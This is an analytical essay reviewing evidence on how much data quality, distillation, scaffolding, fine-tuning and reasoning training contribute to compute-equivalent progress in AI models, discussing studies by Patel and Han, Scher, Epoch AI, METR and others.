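This evidence makes it very plausible that data plays a substantial role, but doesn't measure how large that role is. Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better, so part of its lead came from more compute. High spending on data suggests that laboratories find it valuable, perhaps for abilities they couldn't get otherwise, but is weak evidence of how much compute it saves. Millidge admits to presenting no detailed evidence and describes the case as, in theory, "just vibes".

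An older comparison is just as hard to interpret. A commenter on Byrnes's essay found that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test using roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter saw no algorithm in Gopher's paper to explain this. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times more text from books, but conceded that unpublished techniques could explain Gopher's efficiency equally well.

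Millidge proposed training an old and a new model design on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran nearly this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained every combination. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

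The two factors shouldn't be multiplied, though. Their product is 44, but the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data was only about 15 times as compute-efficient as the 2019 pair. The gains therefore seem to overlap more than Patel and Han suggest. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

Their choice of tests probably made the gains from better data look larger. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and newer filters select text that suits such questions. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection with many scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the 2019 collection. The ranking might have been very different on coding tests. The experiment also starts after the transformer arrived,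 so it misses the largest gain in the history that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. But it misses much of the improvement in data too, since none of the text came from paid experts or was written by stronger models for use in training.

### Filtering may matter less in large runs

Patel and Han suspect that their data gain would shrink in larger models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. Two other studies point the same way. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested how strictly to filter at different budgets and fitted the rule

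F = 4 × 10^(-5) × C^0.25

where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C the training compute. The rule gives about 2 per cent at 10^19 FLOP, 7 per cent at 10^21 and 22 per cent at 10^23. It would reach 100 per cent at about 4 × 10^25, although that is an extrapolation, and the text in question had already been through some cleaning. The shift towards lighter filtering was also much slower when the model's size stayed fixed and only the amount of training text grew.

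Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether unfiltered web text eventually produces better models than filtered text. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, passing over the data many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without filtering, however long it trained. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually outperformed those trained on any of the filtered versions. A model of that size even improved when given extra pages with their words in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together.

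In samples of up to 10 billion tokens, the amount of training needed for raw text to outperform filtered text grew faster than the sample size. Mohri and colleagues projected that with the full 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake text selected by one standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck, as it still is.

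The data share that Patel and Han measured at 10^19 FLOP is probably too high for the largest models, at least for filtering. The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grows with scale. We can't infer much from either trend about expert-written or synthetic data, which add material that the web doesn't have.

### Catching up is easier than leading

Distillation helps a laboratory that is catching up more than one at the frontier. A laboratory trying to match an existing model can train on that model's outputs, and it also knows the goal is achievable. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, though it can still train on its own models' best outputs. Catch-up progress can therefore be much faster than frontier progress. The opposite is also conceivable, because a more efficient method could matter most at the frontier if each further step there takes an enormous amount of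 extra compute.

The compute a developer saves by copying a stronger model depends on the test used to measure it. Epoch AI estimates that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and more than a hundredfold on the MATH benchmark. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 per cent on MATH, compared with R1's 97, but only 34 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 72. Epoch AI's author tentatively guesses that distillation saves compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth.

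The fastest published estimates of progress concern catching up. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks, and proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a score on the index, such as 20.
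2. List each model that reached it with less training compute than any model before.
3. Fit a line to the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates. The slope is the rate of progress at that score.
4. Repeat for other scores, five points apart, and average the slopes.

The average slope, weighted by how much Scher trusted each one, implies that the compute needed to match a given model falls nearly 60-fold a year, or 1.76 orders of magnitude. The median slope implies a 16-fold fall. Scher's overall guess for the next year, based on these slopes and other studies, was a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

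Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result was largely due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less compute without much real progress. When Scher reran the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the original claim had been wrong.

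Shah also thought the spread of the results showed that the method was unreliable, and this objection is stronger. The slopes in the main analysis ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest came from a score of 45, which Grok 3 was the first to reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, and it is implausible that methods improved that much in a week. Without the slope for this score, the weighted average would be about 25-fold a year instead of 57-fold. Scher replied that the spread was a reason to doubt any particular number, but that even the low results were mostly above the threefold rate he had previously believed.

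Shah and Scher still disagreed about what to count as algorithmic progress. Shah pointed out that developers of newer models are more likely to have optimized them for the benchmarks and to have used reasoning training, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Scher agreed about the benchmarks but considered reasoning training an algorithmic advance, much like the transformer. Both are right about reasoning training, and whether to count it depends on the purpose of the measurement. If the purpose is to measure the total compute needed to do a task, a model that takes little compute to train but writes ten times as much for each answer saves less than its training compute suggests.

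Scher and Shah ended up making similar forecasts. In September 2025, the model known to have reached a score of at least 65 with the least training compute was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. For 29 September 2026, Scher predicted about 1.9 × 10^23, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, with an 80 per cent range from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Like Scher, Shah considered three times a year too low for catch-up progress. The date has passed, but neither forecast appears to have a published result. A fair test would need scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected the index's mix of tests to change.

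Copying stronger models can't be the whole explanation for the high rates, although Scher deliberately included distilled models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to exclude distilled models from its main analysis and got similar results when it included them. However, developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the main analysis.

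### Why the price of a fixed score falls

Buyers see catch-up progress as lower prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so a model that reasons at length counts as more expensive. Then they fitted

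ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of the score) + β₂t

where t is time in years. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results use only models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can download and host these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in chips, about 1.4-fold. The table gives yearly factors with 90 per cent intervals, and a factor below 1 means the price rose.

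| Benchmark | All best-value models | Best-value open models, adjusted for hardware | All open models, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 0.85 (0.43 to 1.7) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) | 1.9 (0.96 to 3.6) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

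The headline estimate that algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed score about threefold each year applies to the cheapest models at each level of performance. Among all open models, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond did not clearly fall, perhaps because many developers were optimising for speed or for other abilities. The rate also varied with the score. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

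A threefold yearly fall is close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for pretraining, and Tadepalli treats the agreement as a reason to combine the two. Byrnes considers it a coincidence and thinks running costs fall mainly because developers distil ever better frontier models into small ones, so a small model reaches scores that used to require a large one.

A commenter objected that distillation should cut the price only once, because after every small model has a teacher, small models should improve no faster than large ones. Byrnes answered that a better teacher allows a smaller student. If distilling one year's best model into 100 billion parameters gives a certain score, distilling the next year's best might give the same score with 40 billion, which would cut the price again. The commenter accepted this for ordinary distillation.

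The argument is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation and mixture-of-experts designs only as possible reasons why prices fall faster at the highest performance levels. If Byrnes is right, the decline in prices depends on continued growth in frontier training, and would slow if the stronger models being copied stopped improving.

### Where nanochat's saving came from

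Nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 for about one six-hundredth of the training cost, allows a rough comparison of all these influences. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at about $8 per chip-hour. Nanochat's developer, Andrej Karpathy, needed eight Nvidia H100s for three hours. On average, the cost halved every nine months over seven years. The training data also changed. GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, and nanochat from FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully selected collection of educational text.

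Byrnes guesses that data contributed a factor of 8 to this saving. That is the largest factor in the breakdown, but only about a third of the saving on a logarithmic scale. Only the hardware factor, 6, is based on an outside estimate, a 30 per cent yearly improvement in operations per dollar.

Patel and Han's later experiment gives Byrnes's guess some support. They found factors of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model recipes, close to the 8 and 5 that Byrnes assigned to data and learning algorithms. But their combined gain was only 15, while Byrnes's two factors multiply to 40, so the optimisations or the hardware may have contributed more than Byrnes supposed. Nanochat's training run was also small, probably under 10^20 FLOP, and strict filtering still helps a lot at that scale.

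## How much do fine-tuning, prompting and tools add?

A developer can also improve a model that it has already trained. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to put such gains into one unit, the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They called the techniques post-training enhancements and sorted them into five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or web browser;
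- prompting, or changing the text that the model receives, for instance by adding solved examples;
- scaffolding, the software around a model that structures its steps, stores its notes and passes work between copies of it;
- solution choice, where the model produces several answers and a procedure picks one to submit;
- data, meaning better examples for fine-tuning.

### Converting the gains into training compute

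Davidson and colleagues estimated these compute-equivalent gains from published papers, without running experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one, and compared the training compute of the two.

Toolformer, a typical case, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, compared with 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3, but outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. If we ignore other differences between the two models, a model without this fine-tuning would need at least 20 times as much training compute to match Toolformer on these questions.

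Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and many had gains above 20, usually with a one-time use of less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. The table lists four of the techniques.

| Technique | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; over 7 on other questions; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
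| Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning | About 9 or more on several tests | None | Up to 10× |
| Verifier, a fine-tuned copy of the model that rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on mathematics word problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| InstructGPT, which combines instruction tuning with RLHF | Over 3,900 at following instructions; over 130 on some language tests; none on many others | 0.3% | Unchanged |

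### InstructGPT's three answers

The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying two results. Human judges compared answers from versions of GPT-3 of different sizes. Fine-tuning on human-written examples raised the ratings more than making the model 30 times larger did, and RLHF then raised them more than a further 130-fold increase in size did. Checking the combined figure directly would require a model without fine-tuning that had about 5 trillion parameters, 3,900 times as many as the smallest InstructGPT model's 1.3 billion, but the largest GPT-3 had only 175 billion. The ratings also favor InstructGPT because RLHF had trained it to produce answers that people rate highly.

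The gain of 130 is better supported. The smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarising. Both models had trained on the same amount of text. On many other language tests there was little or no gain, so the estimate for InstructGPT can be nearly any number between 1 and 3,900, depending on which tests are chosen.

### Why the figures are hard to trust

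Although most of the figures are lower bounds, selection may have biased them upward. Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain they found on each benchmark, and inventors are more likely to publish a comparison with a larger model when it favours their technique.

The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on the models and tests used. The gain of 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size, so extra compute had improved performance less than it should have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer family of models and a less mathematical set of tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, a mathematical test, the result was 0.05, which would mean that the technique did great harm, even though it helped most on that test. The calculation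 failed because, without the technique, the larger model happened to score worse than the smaller one.

The opposite error is probably more common. If extra compute barely improves a score, even a modest enhancement will seem worth an enormous amount of compute. For Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers, a fitted line gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times more compute on competition mathematics when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible. They didn't calculate a gain for many agents, which are models that act through software, because a language model alone can't browse the web, however large it is.

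Measuring a gain in training compute also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, but it used about seven times as much compute per question. If an answer takes about 200 tokens, this extra compute cancels out the training compute saved after roughly 700 million questions. That could matter to a company with a popular product, but hardly to a researcher with one hard problem.

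The gains from separate techniques may not add up, because two techniques may fix the same mistakes. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode is one of the few cases with published results for each addition. Its developers added six techniques one at a time, and the share of problems solved went from 6.7 per cent to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2. Three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Together, the six techniques raised the score about as much as using a little over six times the training compute would have.

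### An attempt at a forecast

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn such figures into a yearly trend. They were working on risk assessments for SaferAI, which needed to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model might become as people found better ways to use it.

They began by adjusting each gain to a hypothetical average task. They then guessed how well each technique would combine with earlier ones of the same type, and expressed the guess as an exponent between 0 and 1. Solved examples in the prompt had a gain of 26, for instance, and chain-of-thought prompting a gain of 3 with an exponent of 0.5, so the two together came to 26 × 3^0.5, or 45. To combine the five types, they ranked the totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and calculated

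total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The gains multiply in full if M is 1, and only the largest gain counts if M is 0. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, partly by intuition, which gave a trend of tenfold gains each year. The yearly gain would be about fourfold with an M of 0.3 and about 40-fold with 0.8.

The cumulative totals are even more sensitive to M. By late 2023 the five types stood at 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula combines these into a total of about 1,200 if M is 0.3, 45,000 if it is 0.6 and 2.4 million if it is 0.8. No published experiment showed which value was closest. In the one check that Lifland and colleagues found, two scaffolds that they expected to overlap, ReAct and LATS, together had slightly more than their separate effects combined on a question-answering test. But those gains were estimated from a line drawn through the scores of only two models.

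Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. Newer techniques often use more compute per answer, so part of the trend comes from that extra compute. The gains must also have a ceiling. They thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which caps the gain on that task at under 10,000 times. At ten times a year, enhancements would reach that cap within four years. They recommended experiments and suggested that later forecasts track raw scores instead of compute-equivalent gains.

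### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 programming, security and question-answering tasks. With a basic scaffold, the model succeeded at 5 per cent of them before any fine-tuning. The version that OpenAI had fine-tuned by June 2023 succeeded at 30 per cent, a gain about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These additions raised the score to 38 per cent, but the increase could have been due to chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than the basic one.

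METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the unrefined model, so the effect of OpenAI's fine-tuning may look larger than it was. METR also had limited means of fine-tuning GPT-4, so it may have missed gains that OpenAI could have found. Still, the result suggests that most of the easily available improvement came from OpenAI's own post-training.

Later studies have found larger effects from scaffolding. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions, with three attempts at each question and predictions registered in advance. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before it started. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points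 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that hit a software fault, which mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than how the scaffold organised the work.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared the effects of changing the scaffold and changing the model, using public results on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores were typically 15.6 points apart when one model was tried with several scaffolds, and 12.0 points apart when one scaffold was tried with several models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6 to 63.4 per cent across nine scaffolds.

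These ranges don't prove that scaffolds matter more than models, because teams chose their own combinations and some teams worked harder on theirs than others. Even repeat entries with the same named scaffold and model typically differed by 5.4 points. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the two effects are of the same order of magnitude.

Two broader comparisons seem to contradict each other. *General Agent Evaluation* tested every combination of five agent designs and three models on six benchmarks, and found that the choice of model explained 85 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of design. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public agent leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did.

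Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compared. The five agents in *General Agent Evaluation* were general-purpose designs that nobody had adapted to the tests, while most of the scaffolds on the leaderboard were built for a particular benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues also adjusted for price, which removes much of the difference between models because better models tend to cost more. Neither result gives a general ratio, because the share of variation due to each depends on how different the chosen models and scaffolds are.

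Scaffolds with similar scores can differ greatly in how many tokens they use and how much they cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a test of two models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Switching scaffolds changed a model's success rate by no more than 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one for about a hundredth of the price. Some of those specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmark so closely that they would save nothing on other tasks.

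Changing the scaffold can also change which model looks best. Gundlach and colleagues found that on GAIA, the test that Starace used, two models had only about a 58 per cent chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A scaffold that helps one model may hinder another, whereas a new architecture such as the transformer improved nearly every model that used it.

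### Do the gains last?

Scaffolds may add less to better models. Scores that Lifland and colleagues collected on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, allow a rough check. LATS, a scaffold that searches through many possible solutions and learns from failed ones, raised GPT-3.5 from 48 to 87 per cent and GPT-4 from about 79 to 94. GPT-4 gained far fewer points, but it also had less room to improve. In log-odds, which allow for this, the gains are 2.0 for GPT-3.5 and 1.5 for GPT-4. However, published scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold ranged from 67 to 87 per cent, so its gain could have been anywhere between 0.9 and 2.1. The benefit of LATS may therefore have fallen a lot between the two models or not at all.

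Newer comparisons also differ on which models benefit most from scaffolding. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared a bare command line with Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Codex raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5 to 54.7 per cent, and that of the smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, from 37.4 to 52.1 per cent. Starace had predicted this pattern of weaker models gaining more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did have the largest gap on the easier questions. On the harder questions, however, the strongest Claude model gained most from the elaborate scaffolds, at least when the faulty runs were left out.

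There is better evidence that elaborate commercial scaffolds offer little advantage over a reasonable simple one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both products are designed to work with a human user, and these tests had none, so they may do better in ordinary use.

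A model can also do unusually well in its own maker's scaffold. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5 per cent when run in Anthropic's scaffold instead of the benchmark's general one, though on only ten scenarios. Anthropic may have trained the model to work with the tools in its own scaffold. If so, the improvement comes partly from the training and partly from the scaffold.

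Scaffolding could still help models in late 2026. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small change to an agent's instructions that helped GPT-5.6-sol on tasks other than those that had prompted the change. The change also made the agent use more tokens, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from better procedures and how much from extra computation. Models can now write scaffolds too. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that a scaffold GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its accuracy on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs by 17 to 22 points. On one platform, scaffolds written by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 31 points.

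Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may build whatever tools they need, but expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, goes further and expects that the "language models" people use will soon be what we now call scaffolds. It would then make little sense to ask what a scaffold adds to a model, because nobody would use the model without one.

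So far, new techniques have more often replaced earlier ones than added to their gains. On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 81 per cent with a method that writes its own tests, 85 when a planning method was added, 91 with a different scaffold that reflects on its mistakes, and 94 with LATS. Only the planning method built directly on the one before it. LATS borrowed ideas from several predecessors, and its inventors estimated its running cost at about 168 times that of a single answer. Developers have also built some techniques into the model itself. They now train models to reason step by step, so prompting for this adds less.

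When this happens, the old gain becomes part of the new model's score. Multiplying the yearly progress of finished models by a separate yearly gain from prompts and scaffolds therefore counts some improvements twice. Better testing can also be mistaken for progress in the models. In February 2026 Epoch AI gave its SWE-bench Verified tests a better scaffold, better test environments and higher token limits, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly. Epoch AI re-ran key models and took the older results off its default graph, which avoided this mistake.

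## Is reasoning training a general method or a kind of fine-tuning?

Developers used to get step-by-step reasoning by asking for it in the prompt. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to reason this way, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers reached through long written reasoning. Like fine-tuning, this training starts from a pretrained model. But it has raised scores in many fields and now uses a lot of compute, which makes it look more like a general method.

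### How a model learns from checkable answers

The training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the general approach. In GRPO, a widely used version, each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, each with its own reasoning.
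2. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive A become more likely and those of answers with a negative A less likely.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. These scores depend only on the answers, not the reasoning. If checking an intermediate result tends to lead to right answers, the model will do it more often.

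When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get at least one right answer in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16. How much the training can achieve therefore depends heavily on what the model could already do.

Reasoning training at first used little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reasoning training, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much compute on this stage for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

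Reasoning training is a general technique, since any developer can use it on any problem with a checkable answer, but the effect of a single training run can be much narrower. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse.

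### What the gain is worth in training compute

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. On the science test GPQA Diamond, it would need about 9 times as much as GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Estimates on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of the AIME competition, including some for Anthropic's Claude models, were mostly between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of around 10. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute used to train the models.

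Only part of this gain comes from the training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could compare the two modes. Training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of roughly three. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so the factor attributed to training includes some extra computation at run time. The comparison also assumes that Claude 3.7 is essentially Claude 3.5 with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

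Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger improvement than the transformer, at least on these tests. That is reasonable if the transformer brought about a sevenfold gain, as Ho and colleagues once estimated, but not if the gain was in the hundreds, as Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for large training runs.

The gains were broad. Only about 10 per cent of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The exceptions included creative writing and guessing where someone took a photograph. But benchmarks mostly consist of questions with clear answers, which are the easiest to train on, so the share of ordinary work that benefits may be smaller. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 for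 models without reasoning training, though developers may simply have put less effort into those.

### How GPT-5 beat a model with more training compute

Until GPT-5, each numbered GPT model used around 100 times more training compute than the last. GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, but did better on many useful tasks such as programming and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reasoning training. In its illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

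OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. Epoch AI, reconstructing the decision from outside the company, argues that this would have taken too long because larger models are slower to experiment with, suitable training problems were scarce, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors. The tenfold saving in the illustration also comes from Epoch AI's rough estimates, so GPT-5 is a plausible example of the gain but not a separate measurement of it. The saving applies only to the final training run, but OpenAI's projected spending on compute for all research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

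Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, after which further increases would require a much bigger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

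Training compute for the best models had already been growing slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. In its 2026 essay on software progress, Epoch AI still saw little growth over the previous year. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute, so it isn't clear whether the prediction was right.

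### Does the training create abilities or draw them out?

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert argues that reasoning training draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining. He compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams often gain more from adjusting the car during the year than from the next year's chassis. His main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can improve a model's mathematics far more than fine-tuning on up to 14 million worked examples. Comparing these numbers somewhat overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning, because the model makes many attempts at each problem and learns from them all.

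Yue and colleagues tested the idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

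Both results can hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and training changes this to 80 per cent on one and zero on the other. The average success rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

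The base models' success came from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems the base model could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts. Whether an ability was "already present" is a matter of degree, since random typing would also produce a right answer eventually, and one right answer among 128 is of little use to someone who can't check them all.

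Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Khatri and colleagues describe a project called ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a weaker version of this claim. After short training, a small model solved 29 grade-school problems that it had got wrong before, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Sustained training added modest improvements in reasoning.

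Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, is more sceptical. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. For a later version of ProRL, finishing within the limit accounted for the whole gain on physics problems at the token limit used in training. However, all 20 starting models could already reason at length, so the comparison leaves out any gains from first learning to do so.

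The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities comes from experiments in which models learn to combine skills they already have. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models to apply single transformations to strings of text. Reinforcement learning then taught them to apply one transformation after another in combinations they had not seen, including longer chains than any in training. Next-token training on the same data did not teach them this. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result with chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains only if the model had first seen some two-part examples.

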